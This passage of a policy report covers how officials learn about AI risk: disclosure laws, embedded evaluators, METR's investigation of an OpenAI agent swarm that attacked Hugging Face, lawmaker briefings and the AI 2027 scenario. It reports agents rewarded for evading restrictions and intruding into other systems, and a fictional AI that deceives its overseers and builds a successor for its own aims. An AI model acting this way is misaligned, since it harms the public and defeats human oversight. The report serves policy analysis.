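Companies under commercial pressure can be late to publish what they promised. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and on how outside groups helped assess their risks. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next year, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month for a fuller safety evaluation. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who complained.

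Legal duties are harder for companies to delay. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. Companies can comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which calls for detailed documentation, safety evaluations and formal risk management. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only one chapter, but the Act still binds both. From August 2026, the Act also lets the AI Office demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies. Much of what a company submits goes only to regulators, so members of the European Parliament may learn little from it.

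California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office and protect whistleblowers. They must also send that office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is one of the few duties anywhere that covers unreleased models, but the companies write the summaries and do the assessments themselves. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

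Egan and colleagues argue that the federal government should monitor threats to national security because state offices lack the expertise. They also warn that blocking state laws without replacing them would leave nobody monitoring these threats. A state office that receives an alarming incident report at least knows to ask questions, even if it needs federal help to understand the answers.

An accurate disclosure can also give readers the wrong impression. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators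 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording implies that Anthropic was well below the threshold of two, which it may already have passed.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR could make that comparison because Anthropic had given a METR team access like that of employees, an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, without publishing details that could help criminals or competitors. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require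 them to remove some sensitive information.

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models tested those terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people did the work, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Anthropic said it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, because a paper explaining how Anthropic doubled its pace could help rivals do the same.

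METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR is not a government agency, and the redactions apply to its public report. Unless Anthropic shows officials the redacted material separately, they have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, as they previously did with Anthropic's.

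OpenAI announced a similar programme in mid-November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. When models improve every few weeks, even a short delay can make a finding much less useful.

A month before METR's move into Anthropic became public, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that such an arrangement couldn't work. Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with similar ties would have to decline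 the audit.

The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal right to be inside Anthropic. It relies on a voluntary commitment from the company and the White House accord's general pledge to work with outside evaluators. The complaint about staffing is also fair. Anthropic has at least 1,334 employees, the number who answered its August poll, so the November assessment had roughly one full-time evaluator for every 500 employees.

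METR's record is fairly good evidence that it does not go easy on Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automating AI research, and Anthropic prepared changes in response. Close ties between the two may still influence which questions METR asks, and readers of its reports could not easily tell.

What evaluators can do with access depends on their expertise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point about the Anthropic arrangement and added that evaluators also need tests they can repeat. Repeated tests are especially important for measuring pace, because a single evaluation cannot show it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a step towards repeated testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access in the same month to their most capable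 internal models and the models' written reasoning. If METR repeated the exercise with the same tests every six months, officials could track how quickly the companies' best internal models were improving.

### Six days at OpenAI

The hardest test of outside access so far came in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and what they could not see.

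OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions about what the agents had done and why. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how far the agents had broken into other systems, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI was investigating itself. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

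The excluded questions include some that a government would most want answered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In some cases, agents had been rewarded for getting around a restriction. The cause of the behaviour was outside METR's scope, so METR's report could not confirm or challenge that account.

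The investigation was originally planned for two days, and would have been far worse if it had ended then. On its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. METR then checked a random sample of 100 messages between agents against the transcripts, and estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. The investigators learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

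Even then, people could not read the evidence themselves, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. Sol made mistakes that METR took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. CAISI's whole budget for 2025 would have paid for 25 to 50 such analyses.

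OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, but METR was satisfied that it had marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. In an unusual admission, METR said its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, and they praised OpenAI for sharing so much so early. But investigators have a reason to soften their criticism if they need a company's invitation to examine future incidents.

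In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that there had been several rogue swarms and that METR had been allowed to investigate only one. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the senators written testimony for the same day on how to anticipate such incidents.

Governments can also investigate without a company's consent. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of an investigation into the incident. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would never volunteer, and the company doesn't set the scope. But most attorneys general, probably including Alabama's, lack staff who could make sense of 1,300 enormous transcripts, a job that some of the field's most experienced evaluators found difficult. METR had the expertise but no legal power. A well-funded CAISI with a right of access could have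 both, though a single agency would still face political pressure over what it published.

### The International AI Safety Report

Ministers who need to know where experts agree have a slower source, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first global AI summit, held in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate a panel to comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Governments therefore have considerably less control over it than over UN climate reports, whose main summaries they approve line by line. The report reviews published evidence and does not recommend policies.

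The 2026 edition, published in February, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also said that by 2030 progress could slow, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

The half-hour figure was soon out of date. By May, METR put the 80% time horizon of the best public models at about an hour and a half. Suppose a yearly report stops collecting evidence two months before publication, and time horizons double every four months. On the day the report comes out, its figure will be too low by a factor of 2^(2/4), or 1.4. By the day before the next edition, the evidence will be 14 months old and the figure will be too low by a factor of 2^(14/4), or about 11. In October 2025, Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates between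 editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that one such update played down extreme risk. Whether or not he was right about that update, reports of this kind are prone to the problem. A hundred contributors can agree on a benchmark score much more easily than on the chance of human extinction, so the report describes extinction risk more cautiously. A minister could mistake that caution for evidence that the risk is small. But experts disagree about extreme risks, and a report that described them as firmly as Leahy does would misrepresent what experts think. It would be more informative to give the range of their estimates and explain why they differ.

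The International AI Safety Report's slow process can create something close to common knowledge among governments, which faster channels can't. A confidential CAISI briefing may reach one official within days, but that official can't assume that anyone else has heard it. When a French minister cites the report to an Indian counterpart, both know that experts nominated by their own governments commented on it. That shared knowledge is more useful for negotiating a treaty than a figure that is accurate to the month. But the report is a poor guide for a cybersecurity agency that has to decide this week whether to warn hospitals about a new model.

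### Whether officials should use AI themselves

Officials can also learn about AI by using it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. It warns that as the gap grows, the government will be less able to respond to a crisis caused by AI, and democratic oversight of powerful companies will be harder to maintain. It recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and modernising the government's data systems.

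Forethought also warns against haste. A government that adopts AI carelessly could let others manipulate its decisions, put unsafe systems in sensitive positions or speed up an arms race. The worst case may be that officials delay for years, then rush to install advanced systems after a crisis. Forethought therefore suggests preparing teams of experts who could join the government at short notice.

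An official who uses a good model every day will probably understand its abilities better than one who reads about it. Sacher and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why Anthropic's staff expect so much more from AI than the public does. But everyday use mostly reveals the abilities that everyday tasks require, and somebody who used OpenAI's o3 to draft letters would not have discovered its skill in virology. According to Egan and colleagues, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in 2025 on a test of solving laboratory problems, and most virologists in a survey had not expected a model to beat a top team until after 2030.

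Government offices may also be slow to approve new models. If time horizons double every four months, an official using a model a year behind the frontier has a tool with an eighth of the frontier's time horizon, and may conclude that AI is overrated. A department could reduce this problem cheaply by choosing 20 tasks from its own work, giving them to each new frontier model, and having the same staff grade the results. The test would not cover weapons or unreleased models, but after a year officials would have a record of progress on tasks that no AI company had chosen.

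## Reports from people who brief lawmakers

Most legislators have no institute to test AI models for them and little time to read METR's reports, so they learn about AI partly from people who ask to meet them. Some of those people have published accounts of the meetings, and the fullest come from ControlAI, which campaigns in Britain for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI wants lawmakers to be worried, so its accounts need checking, but they describe private conversations that surveys and speeches don't capture.

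### What happened in ControlAI's meetings

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British politicians, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. The briefings therefore reached at most about 59 of the 650 MPs.

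ControlAI asked each politician to sign a statement. Signatories agree that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also agree that specialised AI is useful, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should pass binding rules for the most powerful systems.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Staff also had no time to study the subject. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

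The politicians welcomed the chance to ask basic questions, and they raised objections. One was confident that a company's board would stop it from building something unacceptably dangerous. Some thought an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Others suspected that company leaders were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. Many were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so.

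That last misunderstanding matters for policy, because someone who thinks engineers write a model's behaviour line by line will naturally assume that the engineers can correct it. The 80% to 85% figure is a briefer's impression, since nobody tested the politicians, but it is consistent with other reports. García Martínez quotes an advocate in Washington who met a member of Congress in February 2025. The member did not know that people can't simply read how a language model works. Two months later, the director of a member's district office asked for help explaining what a data centre is.

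### What a signature shows

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported its statement. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, later evaluated the campaign. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and reported that about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

Neither rate measures how many people the briefings persuaded. Politicians who meet a campaign group for 45 minutes are probably more open to its message than those who ignore its emails, and García Martínez began by approaching people with a known interest in AI. The rate may have risen because the briefings improved, or because supporters were by then introducing ControlAI to colleagues they expected to agree. Some signatories, such as Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, already knew the subject well.

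There was also no control group. Media coverage of AI was growing throughout the campaign, so some of these politicians might have spoken out anyway. ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing half of the parliamentarians it has not yet contacted, inviting them first, and comparing what the two halves say in Parliament six months later. It would have to count everyone it invited, including those who declined, or the invited group would again be skewed towards people who were already interested.

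Many signatories signed for reasons other than a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. If 48.5% of those meetings each led to a signature, they would account for about 80 of the 125 names, and the other 45 or so people would have signed by email or before their meeting started. The evaluators attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Many of the others may have followed colleagues, as in the example of the ten legislators.

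García Martínez's description of the campaign's growth also resembles that example. The first supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to go first. Support then grew steadily until 40 or 50 people had signed. After that it grew faster and with less effort, because supporters made introductions and MPs saw colleagues they trusted getting involved.

The published totals show this acceleration, but it didn't last. By mid-May 2025 there were roughly 23 supporters, one in three of about 70 politicians, which is three or four a month. The total passed 100 by early December, or about 11 more a month. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, put the total at 112 in late February, and it reached 125 by early May, so growth had slowed to about five a month. In August, the number on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page was still "over 125". The most receptive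 politicians may have signed already, or ControlAI may have turned its attention to debates and legislation.

García Martínez treats a public stance as a sign that a politician understands the issue. A public stance is better evidence than polite interest, since politicians rarely tell visitors that a meeting wasn't useful. But the statement contains no date, so someone could sign it whether they expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2080. Its first claim is also about what experts have said, which a signatory can accept without knowing the experts' reasons.

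Signing also does not commit anyone to a particular law. Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator the evaluators could find who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI's campaign. He signed in May 2023 and questioned the need for strict laws a year later.

Politicians' actions after signing are more informative. The evaluators credit the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk and two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organisation's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it.

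In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Bills of this kind very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister to back the bill, and that the government considered it the wrong approach.

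The briefings alone don't explain that letter, which was dated 11 September, the same week that stark warnings from Anthropic insiders also alarmed Congress (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Congress, though alarmed, still did not agree on what to do.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

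The Torchbearer evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient, and recommended that donors give it more money. They disclosed that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer and that ControlAI could comment on a draft of the evaluation.

Their main figure of 94 new supporters a year includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The total for the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, includes only MPs, and counting only MPs for both campaigns changes the comparison considerably. The table assumes that half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster are MPs, since the evaluators describe the split between MPs and peers as almost equal.

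| Campaign | All supporters per year | MPs per year | Full-time staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 45 | 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 87 | 3 to 5 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The evaluators calculate an overall rate of 94 a year by counting 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests for support to September 2024. Counting from then lowers the rate to about 75 a year.

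The efficiency claim is similarly fragile. ControlAI won about 31 supporters a year for each full-time adviser. Zero Hour's figure is 22 if it had two such staff and 45 if it had one, so it is unclear which group did better. Zero Hour also had about 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs, an advantage ControlAI lacked at first.

ControlAI's result is still impressive because its subject was so unfamiliar. Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and most of the public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge launched. The evaluators also chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes it harder for ControlAI to compare well.

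The evaluators acknowledge that getting signatures is not the same as changing policy. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which started in 2005, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which was much less to ask of them than what ControlAI asks. The campaign also built a coalition of more than 100 organisations and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the campaign began.

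### Industry's access to ministers

ControlAI briefed mostly backbenchers, while technology companies met ministers. Using government disclosures, the evaluators counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The department responsible for technology held 8.7 meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. ControlAI had about one meeting at that level, with the prime minister's office.

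The evaluators caution that the comparison is uneven, because it matches companies' meetings with ministers against a campaign group's meetings with members of Parliament (MPs). Companies also meet MPs, but MPs don't have to disclose those meetings, so the full extent of industry lobbying is unknown. Meeting businesses is also part of a minister's job, and many of the meetings may have been about investment or data centres.

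Similar imbalances exist elsewhere. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. CeSIA's head cites these figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though most of these companies also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

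Companies seeking investment or contracts have a strong reason to tell ministers that their models are improving quickly, so this lobbying does not necessarily make officials underestimate the pace of progress. The companies have less reason to discuss what could go wrong. Ministers who hear mainly from industry may therefore have a fairly good idea of what AI can do but a poor idea of its dangers. The reverse may be true of backbenchers briefed by ControlAI.

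### Congressional staff in 2023

Orpheus's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes 50 to 70 meetings that a pseudonymous staff member of the Center for AI Safety held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Most of the congressional staffers were junior or mid-level aides who worked on legislation.

Orpheus had expected aides to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few did. They usually considered AI very important and were desperate to learn about it, though they had many other priorities. They asked what a large language model was, how to handle deepfakes, and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether Orpheus had a draft bill, but Orpheus did not.

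Concern rarely led to action. Many aides seemed genuinely worried about extinction but were just glad that someone else was working on it. About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or playing a major part in someone else's. Orpheus thought that only about four aides, equal to 6% to 8% of the meetings, both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help pass a law.

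This is far below ControlAI's one in three, but ControlAI counted politicians who agreed to a public statement, while Orpheus counted people likely to do sustained work. ControlAI's rate would presumably have been much lower by Orpheus's standard.

### CeSIA's four levels

The head of CeSIA, the French think tank whose five proposed beliefs for policymakers appeared earlier, offers a model centred on the gap between agreeing and acting. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) divides a policymaker's path into four levels. The last column of the table gives invented examples of behaviour that might indicate each level.

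| Level | The policymaker | A possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people see a big problem | Can name some of them |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI threatens human survival | Explains the danger in their own words |
| 2 | Actively pushes for safety measures | Proposes an amendment |
| 3 | Keeps pushing despite a political cost, or alone | Votes against their own party |

CeSIA's head, drawing on two years of work in France and at international bodies, reports that the median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0. At least a third of the policymakers this advocate has met in international forums had not reached Level 0. Perhaps five people in France regularly discuss these risks with policymakers and journalists. CeSIA believes it was the first organisation to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. It does not name them, so outsiders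 can't check this.

The model is useful because it separates four things that a word like "awareness" combines. Signing ControlAI's statement shows that a politician has reached Level 0, and perhaps Level 1. Co-sponsoring an amendment suggests Level 2.

The scale's main weakness is that each higher level requires more alarm, so an official who has studied the arguments and rejected them stays at Level 0, alongside one who has only heard that some scientists are worried. Policymakers can also skip a level. A minister might push hard for testing because of cyberattacks, or because voters want it, without believing that AI could kill everyone. The levels also don't measure beliefs about pace, so two policymakers at Level 2 could disagree by decades about when the danger will arrive.

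CeSIA's head wants a much larger share of AI governance work to go to advocacy instead of research, and tells readers to discount that view because CeSIA does advocacy. CeSIA's head also claims that few officials have had a serious conversation about extreme risks. This is more credible, since García Martínez and Orpheus independently describe similar ignorance, but all three are advocates with reason to think more briefings are needed.

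### What makes a message stick

The briefers largely agree about what works with lawmakers. García Martínez found that politicians responded to the claim "AI poses an extinction risk" by asking "How so?", a question a campaigner has little authority to answer. It worked better to begin with the 2023 statement in which scientists and company leaders called reducing that risk a global priority, then hand over the list of signatories. Politicians would scan the list and remark that even Bill Gates had signed.

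The explanation has to be plain enough for a politician to repeat to a constituent or a colleague. García Martínez avoids terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems", and uses short lines such as "AI is grown, not built", which means that developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its abilities into code.

Politicians also need to know what action they can take. One stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, ControlAI has raised possible next steps earlier in its meetings. Orpheus learned a similar lesson and would now bring a draft bill and a one-page summary instead of a paper of more than 20 pages.

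These methods do more to help people remember a conclusion than to help them judge it. A politician convinced by a list of famous names has learned what some experts think, and an opponent could bring another list, starting with Yann LeCun. Someone could also repeat a memorable line about how developers make AI without knowing how fast AI is improving, for example that time horizons are doubling every few months.

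### How much one conversation can change

Research on persuasion suggests that a single meeting will have little effect. CeSIA's head cites work by Broockman and Kalla on "deep canvassing", in which canvassers hold personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. Conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes by roughly 0.08 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

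Suppose 30% of the politicians who accept a briefing would have signed the statement if ControlAI had simply asked. A shift of 0.08 standard deviations would raise this to about 33%, so about nine in ten of those who signed would have done so if they had only been asked, without the rest of the briefing.

Briefings may well have a larger effect than that. They last 45 minutes, and most politicians have no settled view of superintelligence, whereas canvassers often discuss subjects on which voters made up their minds long ago. But a minister's adviser has many other meetings that week and may soon forget the briefing. Without a control group, nobody knows how large the effect is.

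CeSIA's head concludes that briefers have to repeat themselves and that policymakers should hear the same message from several independent people. Six conversations would produce a shift of about half a standard deviation only if each worked as well as the first and none of the effect faded. These sources may also be less independent than they seem, since an official can mistake three campaign groups that have all read the same reports for three separate confirmations.

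### Blunt or gradual

Briefers disagree about how early and how plainly to mention extinction. When ControlAI showed its draft statement to several MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians have since signed. Alfour, of ControlAI, says that people who had advised the group to focus on "current issues" instead "were wrong".

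The signatures refute the prediction that nobody would sign, but they don't show that a gentler approach would have achieved less. A critic replying to Alfour's post agreed that campaigning on deepfakes would have been a mistake, but considered it an open question whether demanding an immediate moratorium works better than building support for AISI and better testing. A statement that didn't mention "extinction" might have attracted twice as many names, or led to a testing law that ministers were willing to support.

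Orpheus and CeSIA's head both regret some of their early caution. Orpheus mentioned loss of control only as one of several dangers, and would now emphasise it more. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake. The post argues that a policymaker who adopts a recommendation without understanding the reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

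Both still see some merit in gradualism. Orpheus thinks some people in Washington would lose influence if they said everything they believed. CeSIA's head thinks it can make sense to hold back in a first meeting, and admits that international institutions limit access for groups they regard as pure advocates. Some research suggests that people come to worry about extreme risks through problems they already care about, such as jobs or mental health, which would favour starting with those problems. The two approaches can coexist, with outsiders stating the danger bluntly and insiders negotiating the details of a law.

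García Martínez objects to tailoring the message to each party, because politicians talk to each other and stop trusting a briefer who is inconsistent. This is a good reason not to tailor the message, but a gradualist can still be consistent and honest about where the argument leads.

Briefers who speak bluntly also have a duty to mention disagreement. ControlAI warns on its website that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. That is possible, but a politician should also hear that many experts expect even AGI to arrive much later. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, does tell MPs that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

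### Whether raising the alarm can backfire

Some people who take the risks seriously think alarming politicians could make matters worse. Before the Washington meetings, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Several encouraged the plan, most were unsure, and one prominent figure asked Orpheus not to go ahead.

Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, fears that governments in a hurry will lock in bad rules. The head of CeSIA replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is close to 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law. That reply depends on the estimate, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably prefer to wait for better evidence and better rules.

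Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI safety, worries that people who become alarmed without a concrete proposal may do something harmful, such as founding another AI company to build the technology more responsibly. OpenAI began partly in this way. CeSIA's head partly agrees but thinks the remedy is for advocates to bring specific requests, which they now have, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice.

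Specific requests may not be enough, because politicians draw their own conclusions. A lawmaker who comes to believe that superintelligence is near and would be enormously powerful may decide that the safest course is to build it before China does. Some members of Congress who take AGI seriously already seem to worry mainly about losing that race. A briefer who convinces such a lawmaker that AI is advancing quickly might make a slowdown less likely.

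## Written scenarios and tabletop exercises

A briefing usually ends in a conclusion that a politician can accept or reject, such as the claim that superintelligence could arrive before anyone knows how to control it. A scenario has to describe how that would happen, month by month, so readers can look for the step they don't believe.

An official can accept that time horizons double every four months and still not know what this means for their own office. A writer who turns the trend into a scenario has to decide which company has the strongest model in a given month, who in government has seen it, and what those officials can do about it. Each is an assumption that readers can question.

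The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

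In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AISI before deployment, but the agreement covers only deployment outside the company. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, so AISI doesn't hear about them. A British official who reads the scenario can check whether the real agreements have the same gap.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

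The plot adds dates to the argument that AI will speed up AI research. OpenBrain builds models that are especially good at this research and uses each one to develop the next. The speeds in the table compare OpenBrain's progress on algorithms with what its staff could manage without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of progress on algorithms | What governments know |
|---|---|---|---|
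| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times | A few dozen US officials know its full abilities; China steals it in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is better than any human coder | 4 times | The president has seen an early version by May |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 times | The White House grasps what is happening by August |
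| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | 50 times | Congress and the public find out in October, from a leak |

Readers can use these numbers to say exactly where they disagree. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster than a person. Its algorithms improve only four times faster, because research also needs experiments and good judgment about which ones to run. A reader who thinks those limits are tighter can change the four to a two and ask how much later everything else would happen.

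According to the leaked memo, Agent-4 may be working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, though the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one ending, they vote 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own aims, officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and by mid-2030 AI has killed everyone. In the other ending, two members vote differently and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but a small group of executives and officials holds enormous power.

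### What readers took from it

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had "actually read the paper", referring to *AI 2027*. The critique *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* cites Vance's interview as an example of how people have received the story. It argues that readers broadly take *AI 2027* as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI.

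Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that neither ending is a recommendation. But the misreading is understandable, because China steals a model in the story and OpenBrain's leaders cite the Chinese threat when they refuse to slow down. Readers who already worry about China will find plenty to confirm that worry. One interview is weak evidence about readers in general, though. Vance read the scenario, but he may not have believed it.

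### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

That average covers very different results. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected the best score on the software test SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They expected OpenBrain to lead its rivals by three to nine months, whereas the real American leaders were within about two months of each other.

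The result also depends on the averaging method. The median of the individual predictions is 84%, but the AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because nearly half of the predictions concern computing power. In the story, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 84% of the story's pace it would take 38 months, until mid-2028, and at 65% it would take 49 months, until spring 2029.

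A later review, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the pace at 70% to 90%. In the story, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and pools its computing power, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right.

In the scenario, AI nearly doubles the speed of OpenBrain's software research by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is close to that, though the two measures aren't identical and AI's share of the speed-up is disputed. The scenario is much less accurate about training runs. OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, more than ten times as many as most of the Claude models released in 2026.

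Outsiders have checked the predictions too, which helps with the problem of people marking their own work. The person behind *AI 2027 Tracker*, who has no connection with Kokotajlo's team, uses AI agents to gather evidence and approves each change to a prediction's status by hand.

Even if the scenario's predictions have been accurate so far, that would be weak evidence about its most important part, which nobody can check yet. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain that their account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends and is much better grounded than what follows. They thought the progress from an automated engineer to superintelligence, which takes most of 2027 in the story, could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

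### The model behind the dates

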